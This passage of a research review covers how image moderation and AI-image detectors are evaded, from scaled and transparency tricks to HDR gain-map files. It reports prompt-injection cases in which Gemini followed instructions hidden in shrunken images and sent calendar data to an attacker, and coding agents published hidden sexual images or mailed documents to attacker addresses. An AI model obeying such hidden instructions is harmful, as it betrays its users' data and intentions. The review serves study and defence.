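The advertisers put their effort into volume instead. Yuan and colleagues grouped pictures that shared contact details or sexual content and found 19 campaigns with more than ten pictures each. The largest ran for three months and used 1,314 accounts. Of its 1,325 pictures, 1,238 were versions of a single image. On Tieba, 251 users posted one picture a total of 4,171 times.

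A little arithmetic shows why this works. If each version of a picture passes the filter with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* versions passes is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

An advertiser needs only one version of a picture to get past the filter. If each version has a 5% chance and the outcomes are independent, 50 versions give a 92% chance that at least one gets through. The real chance is lower because versions of the same picture tend to fail together.

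Posting in volume is only worthwhile if accounts are easy to replace. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted these pictures, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still live. Among the surviving accounts, the researchers identified 377 that the advertisers seemed to have taken over from ordinary users. Debenedetti and colleagues calculated that an attacker might have to abandon a dozen accounts to get one picture past a hidden classifier. That would be hard for a private individual to sustain, but not for a campaign that already uses about one account per picture.

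Advertisers also disguised their written contact details to evade text recognition. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes, but those codes still worked in WeChat, the app the advertisers' customers would use. A moderation system that relied on that scanner would have missed the links.

The platforms were not always as strict as the detectors. Baidu sold one of the four detectors and also ran the Tieba forums. Its detector caught 1,546 of the pictures. Only 958 pictures in the set came from Weibo, so at least 588 of those it caught had been on Tieba. Baidu may not have run that detector on every upload, may have set a higher threshold, or may have removed the pictures later. An evader might therefore get a picture online even if the company's own model could recognise it.

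It's unclear how far these findings extend beyond China. In a small check of popular tweets, Yuan and colleagues found six such pictures among 80,000, about a fourteenth of the rate on the Chinese platforms. They suspect that strict censorship gives advertisers in China a stronger reason to disguise their pictures.

### A benchmark modelled on abuse at Google

*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) describes a test collection that includes some of the same methods. Most of the team worked at Google, several of them in the department that keeps forbidden content out of advertisements. They say their 22 alterations, or "obfuscations", resemble ones they had seen people use against Google's own classifiers. They give no counts or examples of the real cases, so outsiders can't check the resemblance. They also write that such manipulation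 happens daily and at scale, but they cite only *Stealthy Porn* for this.

The benchmark uses photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled research collection, and contains no forbidden pictures. Models must sort the photographs into 16 broad categories such as dogs, boats and clocks. The alterations include overlaying icons and text, swirling the image, swapping blocks, applying the texture of another picture, and shrinking the photo and placing it inside another one. For each alteration, the researchers searched for the settings that hurt one strong model's performance most, then checked 50 examples and kept the settings only if people could still recognise the subject in at least 48.

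Developers could train on 19 of the 22 alterations, and the other three were reserved for testing. One of the three puts a coloured pattern over a grey version of the picture, another lowers the contrast in triangular areas, and the third places the picture in a scene, such as on a phone screen. A model scores a point only if it recognises the same picture under all three. This imitates an evader who tries three alterations and needs only one to get past the filter. The measure is demanding, since a model that was right 85% of the time on each alteration, with independent errors, would score only about 61%.

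The researchers tested more than 30 ready-made models, none of which had been trained on the alterations. The best, a large vision transformer (a common type of neural network), scored about 62%. The score was low partly because some pictures had become unrecognisable, but the researchers estimate that scores above 80% are realistic. The best models from each of five families scored 87% together, counting a picture as solved if any of the five got it right.

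Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same type. CLIP was unusually good at recognising a picture placed inside a scene, perhaps because its training data contained similar pictures. Current models are larger and were trained on more pictures, so they would probably beat the 2023 scores.

Training on known disguises helped far less with new ones. Even small models reached high accuracy on the 19 training alterations after training on them. But on the three alterations held out of training, a fairly large model trained on all 19 did clearly worse than bigger models trained on none of them. Adding more alterations to the training data occasionally raised accuracy on the held-out ones sharply, when a new alteration happened to resemble one of them, but did not improve it steadily. A platform that retrains its classifier on last month's disguises may therefore stop those disguises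 but miss new ones.

Stimberg and colleagues also tried adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, which made the models worse at recognising obfuscated pictures. Training on obfuscations did not protect the models against small computed perturbations. Progress on the problem that most researchers study may therefore not help with the one that Google's staff describe, and may even make it worse.

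### What practitioners report

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues anonymously surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems.

Most of their descriptions had little to do with fooling a model. Nine were empty or too vague to interpret, six concerned data breaches, and four described ordinary computer crime, such as using company machines to mine cryptocurrency. Only five described attacks on machine learning. Two involved tampering with training data, and the other three fit the definition of evasion. One of those three was about job seekers gaming a recruitment system, and two were about self-driving cars misreading images. The participants who reported the car errors doubted anyone had caused them on purpose.

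No participant described an attack on image moderation. The closest example was a manual black-box attack on text filters, which one participant mentioned in answer to a different question. The participant had seen users test comments to learn which ones set off the company's abuse and spam filters, then share what they had learned.

The survey is poor evidence about upload filters. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, not from the moderation teams of large platforms, and the largest groups worked in healthcare and IT security. At least 56 of the 139 worked for organisations that were still developing their first models or preparing them for use, so they may have had nothing for an outsider to attack. The researchers acknowledge that 35 participants were academics without industry experience, so the survey may underestimate how often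 attacks happen. The survey does suggest that subtle evasion was not routine across the industry in 2022, or at least that few people recognised it.

The survey helped prompt a better-known paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023). Grosse presented the survey's results at the opening of a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, and the paper came out of that seminar. The paper's six authors came from universities, Meta and two security companies. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against computed attacks.

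The position of Apruzzese and colleagues deserves weight because some of them worked for companies that face such attackers every day. But they wrote a position paper, in which they argue from cases and experience and don't measure how often each method occurs. Cases can show that simple tactics work on real systems, but not that nobody uses complicated ones, especially if a company only learns about the attacks it catches. The paper also isn't fully independent of the survey, since one led to the other.

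### The sceptics' case

The sceptics don't deny that computed perturbations work. They doubt that anyone with a practical goal would choose them, and they had begun to say so before the field studies appeared. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on defence mostly studied "toy games" without a plausible attacker. In the standard game, the attacker receives a picture at random and may alter it only imperceptibly. Gilmer and colleagues asked who would really have to play by those rules, and sorted attackers by what they have to preserve:

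- An attacker who makes an indistinguishable perturbation starts from a given picture, and nobody may notice any change.
- One who makes a content-preserving perturbation also starts from a given picture, but may change it visibly as long as it still shows the same thing.
- A non-suspicious input can be any picture at all, provided that people take it for a genuine one.
- A content-constrained input can also be any picture, provided that it contains a certain kind of content.
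- An unconstrained input can be anything that produces the desired result.

Their example of the second type is somebody who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match. The stream has to get past software that recognises the original, but the viewers want to see the fight and will accept a cropped picture or a film of a television screen. The authors note that people really do this. They put somebody who posts intimate pictures to harass a former partner in the same category, because the victim must remain recognisable. The viewers in that case are neutral third parties rather than accomplices, but the poster still does not need to hide the alteration.

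The advertisers on Tieba had even more freedom. They could use any explicit picture that got through, which puts them in the fourth category. Most of the literature on small perturbations assumes the first category, for which Gilmer and colleagues found it hard to name a convincing attacker.

In a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, asked whether the field had produced any real attacks yet. He judged work by whether it contained new ideas, attacked a real system and assumed a realistic attacker. He argued that researchers were already good at making adversarial examples and should turn to real systems. He suggested content filters, among other targets, because an attacker doesn't know the model or how the software processes the picture beforehand, and can query the filter only a limited number of times. His work with Debenedetti and Tramèr on the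 penalty for flagged queries, published two years later, addresses one of those difficulties.

Attackers also have to get past more than the model itself. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers expect defences to be nearly perfect but let attack papers assume almost anything. They criticise a published attack on software that detects hospital staff snooping in patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who supposedly has full access to the detection model. Even an attacker with only partial knowledge needs about 24,700 of a week's access records, but Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140. If someone did obtain that many, the hospital would have a far larger security problem than a weak model.

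Their most relevant point for image filters is that an attacker has to explore a system before exploiting it, and exploration leaves traces. A long series of nearly identical uploads from one account looks nothing like ordinary use, so a defender could stop a query attack before it succeeds, without improving the classifier. The campaigns on Tieba show a limit to this argument, since an operator with 1,314 accounts can spread the series so that each account uploads about one picture.

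Whether a company should worry also depends on how often attacks occur. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), compare an ordinary model with a robust one that resists attacks but makes more mistakes on normal inputs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that attackers have altered, and *z* the accuracy that the company gives up for robustness. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs no more often on attacked inputs than on others. If all errors cost the same and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even at

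z = p × A.

With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs altered, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points. If only 0.1% of pictures are altered, roughly the share that Yuan and colleagues found, the limit falls to about 0.1 points. The limit rises if a successful evasion does more harm than an ordinary error, as Raff and colleagues point out. If it does 100 times as much harm, the limit at the 0.1% share is nearly 9 points. A platform might well accept that loss for the gravest material but not for mild nudity.

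### What a lack of reports can mean

The sceptics have strong evidence that people who want to get banned pictures to willing viewers have had little reason to compute perturbations, because visible alterations take almost no effort and enough of them get through. But adversarial images are also a problem outside the laboratory. Gilmer and colleagues themselves define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, which covers a blurred advertisement as well as a perturbation of 8/255. By that definition, adversarial images have been in everyday use since at least 2018, and researchers spent years studying a rarer kind.

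It is less clear how rare the computed kind is, because a successful one looks like an ordinary mistake. If a banned picture with invisible changes passes a classifier, a moderator who later removes it has no reason to suspect tampering. To detect tampering, the platform would need the unaltered original, or would have to test whether slight processing alters the classifier's answer. Yuan and colleagues looked for such pictures, but only on two platforms, for one kind of content and with a tool that had to recognise the picture first. The survey participants could report only what they had noticed.

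The field evidence also comes from people who didn't need to be subtle. Fraudulent advertisers, and people who want someone else's harmless photo flagged, can't use obvious alterations. They belong in Gilmer's more restrictive categories, and we can't learn about them from the advertisers on Tieba. The same is true of people who hide instructions for an AI assistant in a picture. Some researchers argued in 2026 that subtle perturbations have become practical for this purpose.

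None of the studies discussed so far documents a case from 2025 or 2026 in which somebody outside a laboratory got a computed perturbation past an upload filter. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients for evasion, but that statement is about software that detects intrusions into computer networks. The picture counts from Tieba and Weibo are eight years old, and free tools have since made computed attacks much easier, so what the advertisers did then is only weak evidence of what evaders do today.

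## How well do commercial moderation services handle altered pictures?

Researchers can't experiment freely on a large platform's upload filters, but anyone can rent a moderation service and send it altered pictures. Audits since 2019 have found that simple alterations get some flagged pictures past every service tested. Success rates range from under 1% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from how strongly the researchers altered the pictures and what they counted as success.

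### The audits of 2019

In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) tested moderation software from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. They used image searches to gather 100 pictures each of pornography, violence and politicians, whom some services detect so that customers can screen political content. Before the pictures were altered, the services flagged 54–95% of the pornography, 30–67% of the violence and 45–57% of the politicians. The researchers discarded the missed pictures and doubtful cases, then altered the rest to try to evade detection.

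The researchers first tried five simple alterations: two kinds of noise, a change in brightness, removing the colour, and reducing the picture to pure black and white. For every service and type of content, at least one of the five got all the flagged pictures through. However, the researchers kept strengthening some alterations until the picture passed, so the 100% success rate partly reflects how far they were willing to degrade it. Removing colour can't be made stronger, and it succeeded in between 0% and 84% of cases.

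Their other three attacks changed selected pixels on the person or face in the picture. Two of these used the service's answers to decide what to change next. Their median number of queries per picture ranged from 50 to 1,710, few enough for the researchers to rely on the providers' free quotas. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of over 90% for these attacks, but only four of the 27 reported combinations of attack, service and content reached that rate, and the lowest rate was 8%.

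Li and colleagues also smoothed the altered pictures before submitting them, to see whether a provider could defend against the attacks this way. Smoothing cut one alteration's success rate from 100% to below 10% on some detectors, but it made no difference on others and in a few cases helped the attacker.

Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, tested four services that label everyday pictures. They altered 100 photos of cats and counted an attack as successful if the service's top label was no longer "cat". Their most effective simple alteration succeeded in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the service. Blending the cat with another picture succeeded in 98% of cases on all four.

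Both results probably overstate the weakness. Microsoft's service had correctly labelled only 58 of the 100 unaltered cats, and the study appears to count the 42 it mislabelled as successes for the attacker. In the strongest blends, the cat contributed a fifth of the image or less, so a label that described the other picture was arguably correct. The study also used no forbidden material, so its results are weak evidence about moderation.

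It's hard to know what the companies have fixed since. Li and colleagues told the providers about their findings and received "positive feedbacks", but they don't report any changes. A much larger audit in 2026 allows a rough comparison, because it also tested Amazon and Google on pictures with the colour removed. Removing colour from pornographic pictures succeeded in 4% and 11% of cases on the two services in 2019, and in 1% to 2% in 2026. The share of unaltered pictures that the services flagged also rose, from 84% and 90% to 96% and 98.5%. The two audits used different pictures, and the 2019 rates are based on fewer than 100 per service, so this is only a weak sign of improvement.

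### The audit of July 2026

In the 2026 audit, Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They used seven simple alterations: two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise and three fixed colour changes.

Written as a formula, the attack success rate (ASR) of an alteration *T* is

ASR(T) = (number of pictures flagged before *T* and passed after it) / (number of pictures flagged before *T*).

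If a service flags 900 pictures and passes 270 of them after the alteration, the rate is 30%.

The researchers tested the services on 1,000 pornographic pictures from a research collection. Each service flagged between 912 and 985 of the unaltered pictures. The three fixed colour changes, each tried on three services, had success rates from about 1% (8 pictures) to 44% (423 pictures). Eight of the nine rates were below 9%.

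An attacker can make blur and noise as strong as they like. This complicates the audit because enough noise turns any picture into static, which a service would be right to pass and nobody would want to look at. Alecci and colleagues therefore set a minimum similarity between the altered picture and the original. For each picture, they kept the strongest version that stayed above this minimum and counted only the service's decision on that version.

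They measured similarity with a multi-scale version of the structural similarity index. The basic index compares small patches at the same position in the two pictures:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)].

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two patches, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances (how much the brightness varies within each patch), and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is high if both patches are light and dark in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂ only prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical patches score 1. The multi-scale version repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the pictures and combines the results.

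If someone adds random noise with the same variance as the patch, the brightness and the covariance stay about the same, but the variance of the altered patch doubles, so the score falls to about 2/(1 + 2) = 0.67. The score is higher in smaller copies because the noise partly averages out. A minimum score of 0.6 therefore allows very visible noise, but the main shapes usually survive.

With the floor at 0.6, one of the two kinds of noise succeeded in about 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the service. Two services differed by about one percentage point, less than the sampling error of roughly three points.

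The index is only a rough guide to what people can recognise. A colour negative reverses light and dark, which makes the covariance negative and sharply lowers the score, although viewers can still tell what the picture shows. The researchers did not apply the floor to the three fixed colour changes. They relied on the index rather than viewers' judgements, whereas Stimberg and colleagues checked by eye that their altered pictures were still recognisable.

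In a further test with no minimum picture quality, the researchers tried every strength of blur and noise on OpenAI's service. Between 86% and 100% of the flagged pictures passed at one or more strengths. These figures are an upper limit because they include pictures that the alteration ruined.

### What the success rate leaves out

Counting only the pictures that a service first flagged can flatter a poor service. If a service flags a share *D* of the forbidden pictures before alteration, the share of all forbidden pictures that it flags both before and after is

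D × (1 − ASR).

A service can have a lower attack success rate than another and still catch fewer altered pictures. A service that flags 95% of prohibited pictures and misses 40% of those once they are altered still catches 57%. One that flags 40% and misses only 20% of those after alteration catches 32%. A service that flagged every picture would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. The comparison between the three services used only pornographic pictures, so we can't tell whether the service most resistant to alterations also flags more harmless pictures.

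Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) reject the measure in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* because, they argue, it can't distinguish a powerful attack from a weak detector. Alecci and colleagues avoid part of this problem by leaving out pictures that the service missed before they were altered. But the service may have flagged some of the remaining pictures with barely enough confidence, and almost any alteration will get those through.

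The rates also depend on how Alecci and colleagues defined a flagged picture, because only OpenAI's service returns a yes-or-no decision. They counted a picture as flagged by Amazon if it received any moderation label, and as flagged by Google if any of the categories considered was rated "likely" or "very likely". A picture that dropped from "likely" to "possible" on Google's scale therefore counted as a success for the attacker, although a cautious customer might block both. On Amazon, a single mild label counted as a flag, so a customer who blocks only the most explicit labels would probably miss more pictures than the audit suggests. Differences between the services' rates may therefore reflect these rules as well as the models.

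A commercial service is only one step in a platform's moderation, and other steps may catch what it misses. But the audit tried each alteration separately, while the advertisers on Tieba and Weibo combined several and posted many versions. It also didn't test optimised perturbations or files that produce one picture for the service and another for the viewer. Its results matter most for small websites that use OpenAI's free service as their only check. Alecci and colleagues advise against that and recommend several layers of checking.

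### Differences between kinds of content

Because OpenAI's service is free, the researchers could also test it on other material. They used a collection of memes that Meta had released for research on hate speech, and violent, sexual and self-harm pictures from *UnsafeBench* by Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), a collection of pictures labelled safe or unsafe.

| Collection | Pictures | Flagged unaltered | Success rate of the fixed colour changes |
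|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 1,000 | 912 (91%) | 1–8% |
| UnsafeBench, three categories | 3,010 | 704 (23%) | 16–35% |
| Memes | 11,605 | 1,337 (12%) | 14–21% |

Among the UnsafeBench pictures, those about self-harm were the easiest to get past the service, followed by sexual ones. Violent pictures were the hardest at most of the minimum similarity levels.

OpenAI's service may protect less well against self-harm than against pornography, but differences between the pictures may also explain the gap. The pornographic collection is uniform and explicit, and the service flagged nearly all of it. It flagged far fewer pictures in the other two collections, which probably contain more borderline cases. A small alteration can move a borderline picture below the threshold, so the table may partly reflect how close the flagged pictures already were to it.

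OpenAI's service does not check images for hate, so it presumably flagged the 1,337 memes for sex, violence or self-harm. Alecci and colleagues left out UnsafeBench's hate category because of this limitation but kept the memes. It is therefore doubtful that the meme results show, as they conclude, a weakness where the meaning depends on words and picture together.

### Do larger models help?

In the 2026 audit, OpenAI's service had no clear advantage over Amazon's and Google's, although its general-purpose model might be expected to recognise a forbidden scene through noise or odd colours, much as people do. Under each of the three fixed colour changes, one of the two rivals missed a smaller share of the pictures it had originally flagged. Because Amazon and Google don't disclose their models, the audit can't separate the effect of model size from other differences.

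Qu and colleagues compared known models directly on 10,146 pictures, about half from the web and half made by AI, in 11 categories ranging from hate and violence to spam. Team members labelled 4,048 of the pictures as unsafe. They agreed with each other only moderately, so no system could be expected to match the labels perfectly.

The team tested five conventional classifiers, most of which cover only a few of the categories, and three vision-language models: OpenAI's GPT-4V and two smaller public ones, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. It scored them by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged pictures that are really unsafe) with recall *R* (the share of unsafe pictures that the system flags):

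F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

GPT-4V scored highest overall at 0.71, but its score dropped as low as 0.61 depending on how the instructions were worded. The two public models scored 0.55 and 0.56. Two conventional classifiers used together scored 0.67 on the categories they cover, so a general-purpose model was not necessarily better. Classifying 1,000 pictures with GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and cost about $20. At that price, a platform checking a billion pictures a day would have paid about $20 million a day.

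Hate was a difficult category for all of them. The best score was 0.53, from a conventional classifier that missed 31% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 17% of the acceptable ones. GPT-4V missed only 14% but wrongly flagged 43% of the acceptable ones. Both missed 58 of the hateful pictures, including some with neo-Nazi symbols.

Qu and colleagues also attacked seven of the eight systems with small perturbations, limited to about 2.5/255 and computed from each system's own gradients. They used only pictures that the system had first classified correctly. Random noise of the same size made almost no difference. After projected gradient descent, the step-by-step attack described earlier, the conventional classifiers still classified at most 0.3% of the pictures correctly, compared with 47% to 71% for the two public vision-language models.

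The gap was much smaller with DeepFool, another attack that uses gradients. The vision-language models were still right about 16% to 47% of the pictures, and the conventional classifiers about 5% to 42%. Projected gradient descent is normally at least as effective as DeepFool at the same budget, so its failures against the vision-language models suggest that it often got stuck and that a better attack would have fooled them more often. Zini and colleagues later fooled similar models more often, though with a budget about five times as large.

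The study left only GPT-4V, its most accurate model, out of this robustness test, because outsiders can't compute its gradients. The study's results suggest that training for the task matters as well as model size. Further training LLaVA on the study's collection raised the average share of pictures it still classified correctly under noise and attack from about 70% to between 91% and 95%.

### Detectors of AI-generated pictures

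Some platforms also run software that estimates whether an upload was made by AI. Someone trying to evade this software may want a faked news photo to pass as genuine, or a fake receipt to pass an employer's check. Unlike the advertisers in the previous section, this person needs the picture to look normal, so small perturbations are a realistic threat.

Mavali and colleagues tested four public detectors with perturbations of up to 8/255, without using knowledge of the internals of the detector under attack. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI-generated picture higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 50%. The detectors averaged 87.5% on unaltered pictures and about 0% under the strongest attack, which prepared perturbations on several surrogates and randomly resized the picture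 at each step.

A result of 0% means the detectors ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. The study defines attacks that make genuine photos look artificial as well as attacks that make artificial ones look genuine. A forger would normally alter only the fakes, and the detectors would probably do somewhat better in that case.

The researchers also simulated the processing that social networks apply to uploads, because tests on live platforms would have broken the terms of service. Their harshest setting, meant to resemble heavy compression or repeated sharing, combined blur, shrinking, strong compression and noise. After this treatment, the detectors' average under the strongest attack rose from about 0% to 28.2%, still well below guessing. Without any attack, the same treatment cut the average from 87.5% to 66.6%, removing more than half of the detectors' advantage over guessing.

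Kurakin and colleagues found that similar processing undid most of the step-by-step attacks they tested. The random resizing in the newer attack may have helped its perturbations survive.

A commercial detector from the company Hive held up better. Its AUROC fell from 98.9% to 76.6% under attack, and Hive confirmed the results.

Newer studies have extended the finding to more detectors. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a public test collection of 216,000 adversarial images from 24,000 originals. They prepared each perturbation against seven detectors at once, with budgets of 8/255, 16/255 or 32/255. The images lowered the performance of every other detector the team tested. In one example, they altered a fake picture that had spread on social media in 2023 and briefly affected the stock market. Sightengine, a commercial detector, rated the original fake with 70% confidence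 and the altered version real with 91% confidence.

The collection represents a worst case. The two larger budgets can leave visible noise, and the researchers saved the pictures without the recompression that a social network would apply. They say a detector that fails on the collection is not robust, but passing does not prove that a detector is robust. Some detectors had trouble even with unaltered pictures, and two published ones did no better than guessing until the researchers retrained them on similar material.

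The most recent of these studies concerns a different kind of detector, which passes a picture through an autoencoder (a network that compresses the picture and rebuilds it) and measures how much the result differs from the original. The difference tends to be smaller for AI-generated pictures than for photographs, so the detector needs no training on examples of fakes. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) added imperceptible perturbations that increase the difference, so that fakes pass as real. The attack greatly reduced the performance of three such detectors, even after the kind of degradation that pictures undergo in practice. Perturbations made for one detector also worked on the others, because all three rely on the same principle.

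Jonas Ricker and Asja Fischer co-wrote all three of these studies, so the studies are less independent than they look. Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, from February 2026, comes from another team and uses much cruder methods. The company tested seven commercial detectors on pictures from five current AI image generators. Before any alteration, the detectors caught between 36% and 95% of the pictures. The company then applied a bundle of ordinary edits, including slight rotation, blur, grain, cropping and JPEG compression, in a mild and a strong version. It reports that the three best detectors' rates fell from 90–98% to 11–36%.

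The drop depended on the generator, and the best detector remained usable on pictures from one of the two generators in this part of the test, even after the strong edits. Because the edits were applied together, the test can't show how much of the damage came from compression and resizing, which platforms apply anyway. Succinct Labs argues that cryptography should prove which pictures are genuine, so poor results for detectors help its argument. However, it registered its main hypothesis before the experiment and published its pictures and scores, so others can check them.

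## What if the checker and the viewer see different pictures?

The audits of commercial moderation services tested files that produced the same picture in the software and on a viewer's screen. But some files produce one picture in the moderation software and a different one on the viewer's screen. The classifier may label its picture correctly, but it never checks the one people see. Someone can also disguise a message so that people can read it but a model that receives the same pixels can't.

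### Shrinking the picture

Software usually shrinks an upload before a classifier receives it. Suppose that a picture of 4,000 × 4,000 pixels has to become 224 × 224. Each pixel of the small picture then stands for about 319 pixels of the original. The simplest method copies one of them and ignores the others, so the share of pixels it uses is

(224 × 224) / (4,000 × 4,000) ≈ 0.3%.

Everything the classifier receives comes from 0.3% of the image's pixels, so anyone who controls those pixels controls its input. The other 99.7% can show a different picture, and viewers will hardly notice the scattered pixels that don't belong to it.

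In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) automated this attack. They made a picture that looked like a sheep at full size and like a wolf after software shrank it. Baidu's image-recognition service labelled it "Grey Wolf" with 94% confidence, which was correct for the shrunken picture its model received. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, although these companies kept their scaling methods secret. Most software uses one of a few public methods, so the researchers could find the right one by trial and error.

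Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained why smoother methods can fail too. These methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average over a small window of the original. Let β be the distance between the centres of neighbouring windows, which equals the old width divided by the new one, and let σ be the width of a window. If σ is smaller than β, there are gaps between the windows, and the share of pixels that counts at all is roughly

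(σ / β)².

In the example, β is about 17.9, so a window two pixels wide, as in the common bilinear method, uses just over 1% of the picture. A method that averages all 319 pixels equally is much safer, because an attacker would have to change most of them to shift the average much, and viewers would notice the changes.

Quiring and colleagues also proposed a defence that cleans up the pixels the scaling method relies on. They claim it stops every variant of the attack, and they tested it against attackers who knew about it. This claim would be hard to believe about a neural network, but researchers can analyse a scaling method completely because it is a short, known formula.

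Five years later, commercial AI products still had the weakness. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security company Trail of Bits hid instructions in pictures so that the text became legible only after the pictures were shrunk. In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to the command-line version of Google's Gemini. Gemini followed the hidden instructions and sent the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address. It didn't ask for confirmation because the test used a Zapier add-on with its default settings, which approve every action automatically.

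The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, on Google Assistant on an Android phone and on Genspark, another AI assistant. In Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, users saw the full-size picture, so they couldn't tell what the model received. Trail of Bits doesn't report how often the attack succeeded. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the shrunken picture. A talk with the same title at Black Hat Europe (2025), a security conference, extended the idea to sound files and other kinds of image processing.

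To evade an upload filter this way, an attacker would put a harmless picture in the few pixels that the filter keeps when it shrinks the image, and a forbidden one in the rest. Social networks may partly prevent this by accident, because recompression disturbs those pixels, and a network that shows people reduced copies might show them the harmless picture too. These studies tested image-labelling services and AI assistants rather than a social network's filter, so they don't show how often such an attack would succeed against one.

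### Transparency and high dynamic range

Attackers can also exploit image formats that store more than red, green and blue values. A PNG file can include an alpha channel, which records how opaque each pixel is. The screen then shows

α × stored colour + (1 − α) × background colour,

where α runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Software that discards α gets only the stored colours, which can form a quite different picture. Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, built an attack on this gap. It needs no surrogate model and no queries, since it doesn't depend on how the model works. Xia and Chen claim that it always succeeds. Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, have since extended the approach to video.

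The claim doesn't hold for newer systems. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from November, tested AlphaDog with 100 sexual pictures on six commercial moderation services and nine vision-language models. Five of the services missed all 100, but Tencent's service and eight of the nine models caught every one. The moderation services of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba missed pictures that the same companies' general-purpose models caught. This suggests that the software that decodes the file matters, perhaps more than the quality of the model. AlphaDog also doesn't work with JPEG files, and viewers see the hidden picture only in shades of grey.

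The preprint's own attack, DRJanus, has neither limit. It uses high-dynamic-range (HDR) photos, which look brighter and more detailed on screens that support them. Many of these files contain an ordinary picture, which older software can open, and a gain map, which specifies how to brighten or darken each part of it for an HDR screen. The picture normally shows the same scene with or without the gain map, but public demonstrations since 2024 had already put two different pictures in one file. Shen and colleagues made the second picture more faithful and harder to recognise as a trick, then tested what an attacker could do with it.

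The researchers chose 100 sexual pictures that all six moderation services flagged when shown them directly. The nine vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also flagged all 100. The researchers then made files that would show the sexual picture on an HDR screen and a harmless photo in older software. None of the 15 systems flagged any of these files.

The 1,500 misses in 1,500 attempts are less surprising than they may seem, because every file contained the same harmless photo. A system that ignored the gain map received the same picture 100 times, so testing one file per system would have shown almost as much. A better classifier wouldn't have helped, because the systems correctly classified the photo they received.

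The attack works only if the gain map survives the upload and the viewer's software and screen apply it. A platform that converts uploads to ordinary pictures removes the hidden content, even if it isn't trying to block the attack. Viewers without a suitable screen see the harmless photo, and those whose screens have too little extra brightness may see a mixture of the two. However, Android and Apple devices, Instagram and Threads now support such files. When ten people with suitable devices compared DRJanus pictures with the originals, none noticed a difference.

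Shen and colleagues reported the problem to the companies concerned. One large, unnamed social media platform confirmed it, rated it high severity and paid them a reward, while the other companies were still reviewing the reports. The rating suggests that the conditions the attack needs exist on at least one major platform. Shen and colleagues don't report any use of the attack outside a test.

DRJanus could also get past human review, which an ordinary perturbation can't. If a reviewer's screen shows only the harmless version of the photo, the reviewer may reject complaints from users who saw the other one.

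The researchers also tested five AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Each agent faced two types of case, 120 of each, in a closed test environment. In the first type, the user asked for something like a newsletter or a product catalogue with pictures suitable for a general audience, and the files hid sexual content. In the second, the two versions of the picture contained different facts. For example, the user saw one email address and the agent received another, so the agent sent a document to the attacker.

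OpenAI's Codex, ZCode and Kimi Code failed every time. Claude Code failed in all but two cases, in which it examined an unusually large file and found the hidden picture. DeepSeek's agent published hidden sexual pictures in only 32% of cases. It kept rechecking the pictures and inspected the files' metadata, but averaged 7.8 minutes per run, compared with about one minute for the others. It still acted on the false facts in 95% of cases.

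In a separate demonstration, the ordinary version of the picture contained a computed perturbation, while the HDR version showed a harmless meme. A public model given the ordinary version produced the sentence the attacker had chosen. An attacker who can hide the whole perturbed picture from the viewer does not need to keep the perturbation small.

### Checking that the two versions agree

A platform could run its classifier on both versions of an HDR photo. That would catch hidden sexual content, but not two harmless versions that show different email addresses. Shen and colleagues therefore propose comparing the versions with each other.

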